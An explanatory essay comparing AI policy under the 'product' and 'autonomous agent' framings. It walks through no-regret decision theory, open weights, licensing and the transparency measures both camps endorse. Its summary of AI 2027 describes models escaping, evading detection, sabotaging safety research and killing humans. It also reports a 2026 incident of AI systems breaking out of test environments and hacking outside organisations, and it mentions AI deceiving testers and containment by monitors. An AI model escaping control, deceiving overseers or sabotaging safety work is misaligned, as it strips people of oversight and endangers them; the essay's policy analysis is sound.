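# AI policies supported both by those who see AI as a product and by those who see it as an autonomous agent

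## AI as a product and AI as an autonomous agent

Many disputes in artificial intelligence (AI) policy stem from a disagreement about what AI is. People who hold the product framing see AI as a technology that humans build, sell and control, and they expect the law to treat it much like cars, medical devices and software. People who hold the agent framing believe that advanced AI is or will become an autonomous actor that may pursue its own goals and escape control, so it needs restrictions that no ordinary product has needed. Both groups support some of the same measures, such as rules that require AI companies to publish safety information and laws that protect employees who report dangers.

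### Two statements from April 2025

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest statement of the product framing in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and reject the view of it as something like a separate species.

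Narayanan and Kapoor argue that advances in AI methods affect the world gradually. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Each step takes time, and risky uses take longest. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the health-software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. They also note that electricity did little for factory productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned their factories around production lines. If AI follows that pattern, society has decades to adapt and many chances to intervene.

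In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the two later extended the argument to AI that improves its own design. They wrote that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so a better design does not remove them. They conceded in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself.

*AI 2027*, the best-known statement of the agent framing, had appeared two weeks before their essay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it for the AI Futures Project with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander reworked the prose. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its models to do AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50 per cent faster than they would without AI help. In January 2027 the safety team finds that the newest model, if it escaped, might be able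 to hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. A month later Chinese spies steal that model. By March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a successor that writes code better than any human, and its progress is four times as fast as it would be without AI. Nobody at the company can check what goals the models have acquired. As training continues, the team finds fewer cases of faked data, but it cannot tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying.

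Lifland described the rest of the scenario in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. A committee of officials and company staff sees signs that the AI systems are sabotaging safety research, and it votes on whether to slow down. In the ending the team thought more likely, the race continues, the systems pass on their own goals to their successors, and by 2030 they run nearly everything and kill almost all humans. In the other ending, the company slows a little and moves to a safer design, which works. Lifland admitted that the people in this ending could not be confident of success, and that his team had failed to write a more robust version that seemed realistic.

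Lifland said the team tried to make the story follow the most likely course on the main points (timing, misalignment, government involvement) but accepted that individual details were improbable. For the particular goals the AI systems acquire, he recalled a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. The team thought 2027 was the most likely year, but its median estimates were later. In August 2026 Kokotajlo told Lawfare that 2030 would be rather late for superintelligence, though it was Larsen's median. Superintelligence here means AI that is better than the best humans at everything while also being faster and cheaper.

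In Narayanan and Kapoor's summary of the dispute, rising capability can give AI systems power, and power can lead to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they focus on alignment, which means training the system to have the goals its makers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is a weaker defence than keeping power from the system through access limits, monitoring, fail-safes and reversible actions.

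### Three claims that one word runs together

"Framing" covers claims about what AI is now, what it will become, and how the law should treat it. Narayanan and Kapoor divide their thesis the same way, into a description, a prediction and a prescription.

The two camps hold similar views of AI today but disagree about its future. Their joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, calls AI a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", roughly AI that can do virtually everything people do. Their views on the law could not be compared until July 2026, when Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group had presented *AI 2027* as a forecast and disclaimed any recommendation, but it describes *AI 2040* as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately combine prediction and recommendation.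 They believe that people's choices decide which future arrives, so they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction.

People's views of what AI is do not determine whether they support licensing it. Someone might expect very powerful AI within five years and still trust courts and insurers more than a licensing board. Someone else might see AI as plain software and still want a regulator to approve certain uses in advance, as regulators already do for medical devices. Support for licensing therefore does not separate the two camps, but they differ on what to license. Those who see AI as a product can support licences for particular uses, such as carrying passengers on public roads, while those who see it as an autonomous agent want to license the model or the chips that train it.

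Engineers use "agent" for software that takes a goal and carries out many steps with little supervision. According to the AI Futures Project, the coding tools of 2025 already behaved "more like employees" because they took instructions by chat and made substantial changes on their own. A self-driving car also acts without a driver for long stretches, but it is still a product for which a company is responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as their model case. Several American regulators shared the oversight, set standards, gathered evidence and could withdraw a licence. Cruise lost its licence after a more aggressive rollout, which helps to explain why it fell behind its more careful rival Waymo. Those who see AI as an autonomous agent make a stronger claim, because they also expect systems to pursue goals their makers did not choose and to resist correction.

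An incident from July 2026 can be interpreted under either framing. AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations, which their developers had not intended, as the host Kevin Frazier recounted to Kokotajlo on Lawfare. A lawyer who treats AI as a product would see companies that failed to contain their own software and owe damages. Kokotajlo, who puts loss of control first among the dangers of superintelligence, has reason to see an early and mild case of it. The incident fits one part of the product framing poorly, because Narayanan and Kapoor place the risks at deployment, after a system has proved itself in less critical settings, and this harm arose during testing. Their remedy of stronger cybersecurity at the organisations under attack would still have helped, whatever the systems were doing.

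### The regimes that follow

Under the product framing, the companies that build and deploy AI are mainly responsible for accidents, and regulation fills the gaps that market pressure leaves. Narayanan and Kapoor cite meatpackers, steamboat operators and mine owners, who competed by cutting corners on safety until governments made them bear the cost through inspections, liability (the duty to pay for harm one has caused) and labelling. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer sector regulators to a single AI authority because a fault in a car and a fault in a hospital have little in common, and because most high-risk sectors already have rules that apply with or without AI. They do not expect liability to be enough on its own, since causes can be hard to prove and the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful products.

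Resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source, should cover the harms nobody foresaw. Narayanan and Kapoor take the concept from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens and centre their policy on it. Phishing, in which a fraudster uses a deceptive email to steal passwords, is an example. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so a rule that it must refuse will either block honest users or fail to stop fraudsters. Email filters, browser protections and staff training work without that information, and they also work against fraudsters who write their own emails. The same reasoning leads Narayanan and Kapoor to favour wide access to AI, because defenders need strong tools and a market with many suppliers has no single point of failure.

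"AI as Normal Technology" favours resilience over nonproliferation, its term for policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on publishing them. The paper argues that these policies are hard to enforce because the know-how is already widespread, training costs keep falling, and criminals ignore licences. It adds that they would probably concentrate the market, and that when thousands of applications run on one model, a flaw in it exposes them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Its final objection is that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, among which it includes the fear of superintelligence.

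Supporters of the agent framing worry that there will be no second chance to get AI right. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises the regime that Kokotajlo's group wants. The United States and China would agree that chip factories may sell only to licensed customers. They would trace an estimated 98.5 per cent of the chips already sold and move them into data centres that inspectors from both countries may enter. Existing companies would go on training and selling models there, under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise in step. In the mid-2030s, development would pause at systems on a par with the greatest human experts, and those systems would work on alignment, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of 2030. The group chose this pace partly because it calculates that a government hiding the remaining 1.5 per cent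 of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

During the pause, safety depends mainly on control. The systems stay in guarded data centres whose connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. Much of this resembles what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Alexander grants that these measures would not contain a true superintelligence, so the plan stops short of building one. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think that people with good AI tools will keep up, and they want control kept at the lowest practical level, with users and the organisations that deploy the systems. In their view, governments and developers that centralise such control create the concentration of power they ought to fear.

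Kokotajlo also fears concentration of power. He told Lawfare that it ranks second among his fears, ahead of world war, job losses and bioterrorism, because a chief executive with obedient superintelligences could dominate a country. He wants to slow development and open the companies to outside checks. Others on this side would go further and stop development. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a speaker from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, presented a draft treaty to pause AI development.

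### Publishing a model's weights

The regimes conflict most clearly over open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. When a developer publishes the weights, users can also alter the model without going through a company.

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is very good at finding flaws in software and is deciding whether to publish it. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons for publishing it. Software makers can find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers exploit them, as Google has begun to do by building language models into its testing tools for open-source software. Independent researchers can study the model's risks, and smaller firms can compete with the developer. Withholding the model would weaken defenders, while determined attackers could train something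 similar.

The agent framing gives reasons to oppose the same release. Published weights cannot be recalled, and users can remove the built-in safeguards through further training, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, points out. In *AI 2027*, the theft of one set of weights leaves China only a few months behind OpenBrain, and that narrow gap influences the committee's vote on slowing down. Publication would give every rival the weights without any need for theft. It would also defeat the purpose of Plan A's data centres, because inspectors cannot monitor a model that can run anywhere. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights".

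Each camp accepts part of the other's argument. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that open releases might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they advise governments to support such releases cautiously for now and to stay ready to change course. That advice suits competition policy better than open releases, because a government can block future releases but cannot recall a model that is already public. Their best reply is that one more model may add little danger when comparable models are already in circulation. On the other side, Alexander admits that no agreement between suspicious governments can hold once a dangerous model can be trained on a university laboratory's equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar practical objection to nonproliferation, and they conclude that governments should not rely on a policy that will fail. Kokotajlo's group concludes that governments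 should use the time the policy provides before it fails.

A natural compromise seems to be a threshold that lets developers publish weaker models but not the strongest. Supporters of the agent framing could probably accept this. In *AI 2027*, an open-weight model is in circulation in early 2026 and causes no disaster. Under the product framing, however, the threshold would deny defenders the models they most need, and only a few companies would have them. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that a letter led by the chip maker Nvidia supports open weights.

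Export controls and licences for models run into the same difficulty, because a change that makes AI safer in one camp's view makes it less safe in the other's. A compromise between the two will not produce a policy that both can accept. Which other policies can both support, and how could a legislator identify them without first deciding which camp is right about AI?

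## What makes a policy "no-regret"

Supporters call an AI policy "no-regret" when its effects would be acceptable whether the product framing or the agent framing is right. The term has a strict meaning in decision theory and a much looser one in public policy, and claims about AI almost always use the looser one.

### The strict sense and the weak sense

In decision theory, regret is the gap between the best result that was available and the result the decision-maker got. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with the heating of British homes. By 2040 many homes may burn hydrogen, or most may have electric heat pumps, and nobody has a sound way to put probabilities on the two. If a planner builds power stations for heat pumps and the country turns to hydrogen, her regret is the extra cost of her plan over the one that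 would have suited hydrogen. In terms of value, the regret of option x in scenario s is

R(x, s) = max V(z, s) − V(x, s),

where V is the value of an option in that scenario and the maximum runs over every available option z. Regret is zero when nothing else would have done better. Strictly speaking, a no-regret option has zero regret in every scenario. Such options seldom matter in politics, because a policy that was best whatever happened would leave little to argue about.

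Climate policy uses the term more loosely. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, defines no-regrets options as cuts in greenhouse gases with negative net costs, meaning that their benefits exceed their costs. IPCC (2007) counts side benefits such as cleaner local air, but by convention leaves out the climate damage that the cuts prevent. The options must therefore be worthwhile even to someone who expects no such damage. The World Bank applies a similar test to measures for adapting to climate change. In the wording quoted by the conservation body IUCN (2022), they must make sense "under all plausible future scenarios, including the absence of manmade climate change". Neither definition requires the measure to be the best one available.

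In the weak sense, an AI policy is no-regret if its net effect is not negative under either framing. Doing nothing passes this test, so a policy can pass without achieving much. The climate convention suggests a more demanding test, in which a transparency rule's benefits to customers, courts and competitors would have to outweigh its cost, without counting any help in preventing an AI takeover. People who see AI as an agent could reverse the test and ask whether the rule helps detect a system with its own goals, without counting consumer protection.

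### A worked example

The values in this table are invented and represent each policy's net effect in arbitrary units, with doing nothing set at zero. "Licensing" means a company needs government permission to train a powerful model, and "open release" means the government encourages developers to publish their models' weights.

| Policy | Value if the product framing is right | Value if the agent framing is right | Regret (product) | Regret (agent) | Maximum regret |
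|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Transparency | +2 | +3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Licensing | −6 | +10 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Open release | +5 | −20 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Transparency is no-regret in the weak sense because both of its values are positive. It fails the strict test because open release would have done 3 units better under the product framing, and licensing would have done 7 units better under the agent framing. No policy in the table passes the strict test.

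Transparency has the smallest maximum regret, 7, against 10 for doing nothing, 11 for licensing and 30 for open release. Choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret is called the minimax-regret rule, which goes back to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage. Anderson and Zachary say the rule is popular with public planners because it needs no probabilities and disregards disasters that the choice cannot affect. Suppose AI were going to cause a catastrophe whatever governments did. A planner who looked only at the worst outcome would choose her policy based on tiny differences in how bad the catastrophe would be under each option. Minimax regret avoids this because it subtracts the loss that all the options share.

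A lobbyist could also exploit a weakness in the rule. Suppose someone adds a worldwide halt to AI development to the list, with invented values of −20 under the product framing and +25 under the agent framing. The best result under the agent framing rises from 10 to 25, so the maximum regret of transparency rises to 22 and that of licensing to 15. The rule now selects licensing, although the values of transparency and licensing have not changed and the halt itself, with a maximum regret of 25, is not selected. Decision theorists call this a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Anderson and Zachary warn that it lets interested parties game the process. The weak sense of no-regret does not have this problem, since it compares each policy only with doing nothing.

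Both tests depend on which futures the planner lists, and adding a future can remove a measure from the no-regret list but never add one. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses an earlier analysis in climate economics that assumed one of six prominent climate models was correct. The paper finds no justification for that assumption, since researchers have studied many other models. AI could likewise fit neither framing. For example, it might stay under human control while a government uses the confidential reports it collects from AI companies to favour its allies. A reporting requirement that helps in both columns of the table could do harm in that future.

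The table also treats the two futures as fixed, as Anderson and Zachary's framework does for simplicity. If policy affects which future arrives, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, a measure might score well in both columns and still be a mistake because it makes the worse future more likely.

A large advantage of the weak test is that it needs only the sign of each value. Minimax regret also needs the size of each value on a common scale, and an expected-value calculation needs probabilities as well. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a principle from econometrics, the "law of decreasing credibility", by which a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it become stronger. It also cites the economist Charles Manski's argument that weak assumptions can identify an area of consensus among researchers who disagree about stronger ones.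 The two camps will not agree on whether open release should score −20 or −2, but they may well agree that transparency scores above zero. Because the test uses only signs, it cannot rank the measures that pass.

### Against compromise and against probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise, the usual way legislators respond to two opposed camps, is unlikely to work for AI, and the table shows why. If effects shrink in proportion, combining half-strength licensing with half-strength open release would score −0.5 under the product framing and −5 under the agent framing, which is worse than doing nothing in both cases. By contrast, they call transparency "unconditionally helpful", so neither camp has to give anything up to support it.

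Their objection does not apply to every compromise. If the effects add up, full transparency plus licensing at a quarter of its strength would score +0.5 and +5.5, so the package passes the weak test although licensing alone fails it. A product-minded legislator should therefore check each item in a "no-regret package" before voting for it, since a popular measure can make the package pass despite an unpopular one.

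Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual method of policy analysis, multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Sound probabilities, they argue, come either from records of many similar events, as in car insurance, or from an exact model, as in poker. Nobody has either for AI catastrophe, so forecasters offer personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. It is also uncertain how large a policy's effects would be, and sometimes whether they would be good or bad. The values are hard to set too, because someone who counts all the people who might ever live will give human extinction almost unlimited weight, and there is no formula for the harm done when a government restricts people's freedom for reasons they can fairly reject.

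In the invented table, the best policy depends on the missing number, the probability p that the agent framing is right. The expected value of transparency is 2 + p, that of licensing is 16p − 6, and that of open release is 5 − 25p. Open release is best when p is below about 12 per cent, licensing when p is above about 53 per cent, and transparency in between. Some people in this debate put p below that middle range and others put it above, so they would mostly still disagree after doing the calculation.

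Probabilities can still be useful. A planner who refuses to name a single figure might accept that p lies between 20 and 50 per cent, and transparency would then be the best choice throughout that range. Anderson and Zachary describe methods of this kind, in which planners set limits on the probabilities without fixing them. They also point out that, under the standard theory of rational choice, any rule that implies no probabilities will in some situation break a principle that most people would want a decision to satisfy, as the minimax-regret rule does when it switches from transparency to licensing.

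Narayanan and Kapoor offer two principles in place of compromise and probability estimates. The first, value pluralism, is to prefer measures that people with very different values can accept. The second, robustness, is to prefer policies "that remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if their main assumptions prove wrong. This is almost the same as the weak sense of no-regret. Value pluralism adds a condition that isn't about outcomes, because a policy can have good results in both futures and still lack a justification that the people it binds can accept. They see California's 2024 fight over an AI safety bill as evidence. Some opponents were companies protecting their own interests, but in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of the scholars objected because the government seemed to be overstepping its authority on unconvincing grounds.

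### Robustness and optionality

Climate modellers use "robust" differently. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) calculates the regret of each candidate policy in each possible state of the world and treats the policy with the smallest maximum regret as the most robust. By that standard, licensing would be the most robust policy in the example once the worldwide halt is on the list, even though it costs 6 units if AI is an ordinary product. A legislator who hears that an AI policy is robust should ask whether that means it is harmless in every future or only that its maximum regret is smaller than that of the alternatives. The IPCC treats low-regret options as one example of robust strategies, so "robust" is the broader term.

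Optionality means keeping future choices open by building up information, staff and legal powers before anyone needs them. Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend this for AI in *Radical Optionality*, and many of their measures also appear on Narayanan and Kapoor's list. But they defend the measures by their later usefulness, while a no-regret measure must do no harm in any future. Winter and Bullock accept that most of their programme would be redundant if AI progress stalled, and taxpayers would have paid for it. A government testing team that never had anything important to test would be a small loss, so it is closer to what coastal engineers call a low-regret measure, one that costs little compared with its possible benefits but may not be worthwhile in every scenario (Coastal Wiki, *No-regret measures*).

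Winter and Bullock accept the small loss because they reason by expected value. They write that even if a measure had a 95 per cent chance of being a waste of money, a 5 per cent chance of improving the outcome of the most important invention in history would justify it many times over. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that kind of calculation but still support transparency rules and whistleblower protection. The two pairs can therefore agree on the measures without agreeing on how to reason about risk, though they may disagree about how much money to spend.

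Coastal engineers add the condition that a no-regret measure must not lock in future choices, according to Coastal Wiki. A sea wall, for example, may pay for itself at any plausible sea level and still encourage people to build behind it, where a later flood will do more damage. The IPCC mentions a similar broader definition, under which a policy must not rule out better options later, but notes that studies of emission cuts have not adopted it. The same concern applies to AI law because, as Winter and Bullock observe, regulatory regimes are hard to change once governments have committed to them. Policymakers therefore need to consider what even a light rule would make harder to do later.

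### Narayanan and Kapoor's four groups

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups, and they describe the first three as "no regret" policies that will help whatever the future of AI:

- **Broad protection of society.** This includes defending the foundations of democracy that AI weakens, such as a free press and fair labour markets. Societies face other shocks too, so the effort pays off without any particular view of AI.
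- **Prerequisites for good defences and good policy.** Examples are research funding, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation, public understanding of AI, and more trust within the AI community.
- **Interventions that help in any case.** These include early warning systems, defences against known risks, incentives for defenders such as software developers to adopt AI, legal protection for researchers, adverse event reporting and whistleblower protection.
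- **Interventions that help if AI is normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control.** Narayanan and Kapoor put competition, open model releases, wide access to AI for defence, and "polycentricity" here. Polycentricity means having several regulators, ideally in competition, instead of one in charge of everything.

Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people with very different beliefs about AI can agree on the first three groups of policies. They also support the fourth, with the same caution they apply to open releases. By separating it from the other three, they admit that part of their programme would be harmful if they are wrong about AI, which makes their claims for the rest more credible.

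Some policies on the list still lack broad agreement. Protecting labour markets may help in every future of AI, but economists and political parties disagree about how to do it for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. A measure can therefore be neutral between the two framings and still fail value pluralism. Incentives for defenders to adopt AI are also doubtful, because someone who expects AI systems to pursue their own goals may not want hospitals and power companies to rely more on those systems for security, at least until there are better ways to check them. Transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and government expertise are easier to defend, because they mostly spread information without changing who makes decisions about AI development.

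### Costs the label can hide

Climate research is a cautionary example. According to the IPCC, most studies that identified no-regrets options left out some of the side effects and the costs of implementing the policies. Their results also varied with their starting assumptions. Studies of particular industries usually assumed that firms were wasting energy, and so found savings, while economy-wide models assumed that markets were already efficient, so every cut in emissions had a cost. The IPCC's *Global, Regional, and National Costs and Ancillary Benefits* concludes that the key question is whether policy can remove market failures cheaply enough.

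Likewise, a transparency rule for AI would add paperwork and no benefit if competition already led companies to publish everything useful. It is worth having if companies withhold information that others need, as Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of mine owners and meatpackers suggest they might. In the invented table, transparency has a margin of only 2 units under the product framing. Hidden costs of 2.5 units in both futures would change its margins to −0.5 and +0.5, so it would no longer be no-regret. Its maximum regret would be 9.5, still the smallest of the original four.

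The paperwork looks light for large companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule before it took effect, so this estimate is untested. Winter and Bullock expect much higher costs if states pass conflicting laws. Small firms are exempt only if the threshold is set in the right place, and thresholds go out of date. SB 1047, a contested California bill from 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the governor vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Lowering the threshold enough to cover such a model would also bring small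 firms under the rule.

Publication can also reveal trade secrets, so Winter and Bullock would have companies send sensitive details to a government agency, which must keep them secure, and publish only the rest. Under the Biden proposal, companies would have reported how they protect their model weights from theft. OpenAI and Anthropic did not object to the basic idea, but both stressed secure handling. A leak of these reports would cost a company money under the product framing, but under the agent framing it could help someone steal a dangerous model. The leak would therefore do more harm under the framing where the rule is supposed to be most valuable. Winter and Bullock doubt that most state governments could handle such reports securely, and would leave them to the federal government.

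Rules can favour the companies already in the lead, because a fixed cost weighs more on a small rival and large companies have the staff to influence how regulators interpret a rule. Winter and Bullock see it as a promising sign that some leading AI companies have asked for mandatory audits. It may be, but those companies could also afford audits more easily than their competitors, so their support shows little about the cost to everyone else. Spreading authority across several regulators is one remedy for regulatory capture, but Narayanan and Kapoor place it in their fourth group, with measures that might make a superintelligence harder to control. A legislator therefore cannot add it to a package and still call the whole package no-regret.

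The weak test can miss opportunity cost because it compares a measure only with doing nothing. Legislatures have limited time and regulators have a limited number of experts, so work on one measure can displace work on another. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital on preparation, since the only serious harm would be to innovation. That may hold for money if the stakes are as high as they think, but political capital is limited. Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments already spend far too little on dangers such as pandemics, and they warn against putting AI-specific measures ahead of general ones. A new office for AI reports that took its staff from pandemic prevention could leave the public less safe under either framing.

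The last risk is that regulators do the job badly. Winter and Bullock fear that an unprepared government will harm the industry without helping the public, so they argue for building expertise early. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who criticises American agencies for a "procedure fetish" and warns that poor performance destroys the legitimacy that procedure is supposed to provide. Incompetence does less harm under an information rule than under a licensing rule, because a licensing office can block a useful product, while a reporting office may only leave its files unread. Unread files do harm too if the public assumes that somebody has checked them, and if AI is an autonomous agent, one of those files might contain the first sign that a system is escaping control.

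## What both sides have endorsed, and their reasons

When Narayanan and Kapoor published their list of no-regret policies in April 2025, they could only hope that people who feared superintelligence would support it. By November they had written an essay for Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*. Six of the essay's eleven points were about policy.

### The joint essay

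The essay grew out of a workshop that Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended in July 2025, held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. For two days the participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future of AI, and they were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought the wider group together and wrote a first draft from his conversations with them, which the others revised until it represented their views. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended this kind of exercise in April, calling for "adversarial collaborations" between researchers with different worldviews.

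All six writers are most specific about transparency, auditing and reporting. They would require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures. They want independent auditors to evaluate systems regularly during training and again at the end, and developers to publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe. They support stronger whistleblower protection and "safe harbors" for independent researchers, so that a company cannot ban or sue people for testing its models in good faith. They also call on governments to build enough expertise to follow the industry, evaluate models (especially where national security is at stake) and coordinate defences that someone other than an AI company has to put in place.

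They also agree that it would be dangerous for AI to improve rapidly in secret. OpenAI and Anthropic openly plan to automate their own research. *AI 2027* predicts that this will cause an "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast gains in capability, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect shortages of real-world data and other obstacles to slow it down. Either way, the six want the public to learn quickly about the latest capabilities, the rules companies try to instil in their models, and safety incidents. The essay mentions incident reporting only in this list and does not propose who should report which incidents to whom.

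Most of the reservations concern the other three points. All six agree that nobody has solved alignment, that AI systems will remain misaligned in ways that tests often miss, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier views. Although they had called catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discussed, they had also described deception by AI as an engineering problem and preferred other defences to alignment. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept outside controls for weaker systems but expect them to fail as AI becomes superhuman.

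The group also opposes giving current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres and nuclear weapons. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* side adds that it may make sense to hand important decisions to AI later, after rigorous evidence that it is aligned or under adequate control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to go on controlling AI and deciding how to use it. The *AI 2027* side is more afraid of AI but also more open to an eventual handover, because it expects systems that could make such decisions.

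Finally, the six agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use it against cyberattacks, though they don't recommend "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible". One might not expect this from people who think AI systems may pursue their own goals, and their agreement makes it more plausible that both camps could support helping defenders adopt AI.

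The essay does not discuss licensing, export controls, open-weight models, liability or a pause, the subjects on which the two regimes conflict. The common ground also ends when strong AGI arrives. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival.

### Four lists compared

Others have reached similar lists from different starting points. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, California's governor Gavin Newsom asked three scholars to lead a working group on AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the group's eight principles without taking a position on any bill. Bommasani and colleagues rely partly on history, noting that ExxonMobil's scientists modelled global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative.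 They do not claim that AI companies have the same motives, but they conclude that outsiders must be able to check what companies say about their own products, an approach they call "trust but verify".

They also give an economic argument that closely resembles the no-regret one. They think the AI industry has not reached the "Pareto frontier", the point at which nobody can have more of one good thing without giving up some of another. Companies could therefore disclose more with little or no loss of privacy, security or innovation, especially since they already produce much of the information for their own use. As evidence they cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which major developers averaged 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects on society. These low scores show that companies could disclose more,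 but not that they would lose little by doing so, since a company might be withholding exactly the details that its rivals would pay for.

The table compares the joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor's own list, the California report and *Radical Optionality*. "No" means that the measure is not among a document's recommendations, not that anyone opposed it.

| Measure | Joint essay in Asterisk, November 2025 | Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025 | Bommasani and colleagues, June 2025 | Winter and Bullock, April 2026 |
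|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reporting | In passing | Yes | Yes | Yes, as one kind of reporting requirement |
| Government capacity to evaluate models | Yes | Technical expertise only | No | Yes |
| Better measurement and evidence | Yes, as a research aim | Yes | Yes | Mainly tests of models |
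| Independent audits or assessments | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, after transparency rules |
| Legal protection for outside researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thresholds that regulators can update | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Security of model weights | No | No | Disclosure only | Yes |
| No autonomous control of critical systems | Yes, only here | No | No | No |
| Competition, including open releases | No | Yes, only here | No | No |
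| Delay in overriding state AI laws | No | No | No | Yes, only here |

Only transparency requirements and whistleblower protection have unqualified support in all four, though incident reporting comes close. The California principles omit government capacity, but Bommasani and colleagues say that an incident reporting system needs staff to read the reports, and they suggest that states draw on the expertise of federal AI institutions. The omission is probably because a state working group had less reason than the others to plan a national testing agency.

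The four lists are not independent. Narayanan co-wrote two of them, and both he and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, reviewed a draft of the California report. Reviewing a draft doesn't mean endorsing it, but many of these people had read each other's work before they agreed. The difference in their assumptions is better evidence that the agreement is meaningful. Winter and Bullock see a real possibility that AI will be as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades.

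Both sides can support disclosure but want different information disclosed. Bommasani and colleagues want companies to disclose where they got their training data, partly because of copyright, and how people use their models across the economy. The joint essay lists capabilities, alignment techniques and test results. A law could require both sets of disclosures, but a legislator with room for only one would have to choose between the two camps' priorities.

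### Why each camp wants them

Those who see AI as a product support transparency requirements because disclosures let customers, journalists and courts compare companies' safety practices. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to benefit careful companies and draw scrutiny to careless ones. Those who expect autonomous AI are more worried about what happens before a product exists. If a company's AI systems took over its research, the company could get far ahead of what everyone else understands, and nobody outside would know there was anything to regulate.

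Each side also expects incident reporting to reveal different dangers. If AI is a product, much of the harm appears after release, in situations no developer tested, and regulators who already supervise medicine or transport can act on the reports. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the existing AI Incident Database relies on news stories, so it misses incidents that journalists don't notice. If AI is an autonomous agent, the most valuable report may describe an incident that hurt nobody, such as a system deceiving its testers, because a more capable system might do the same thing with worse results.

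Both sides support whistleblower protection for almost the same reasons, which may be why it appears in every list. Companies can hide hazards, and some hazards are legal. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a developer that releases a model without following its own safety policy. For people who fear loss of control, whistleblower protection matters most before release, when employees may be the only ones who can see the danger. Winter and Bullock cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. They think releasing a similar model without warning would probably have been legal, even though it might have caused serious harm.

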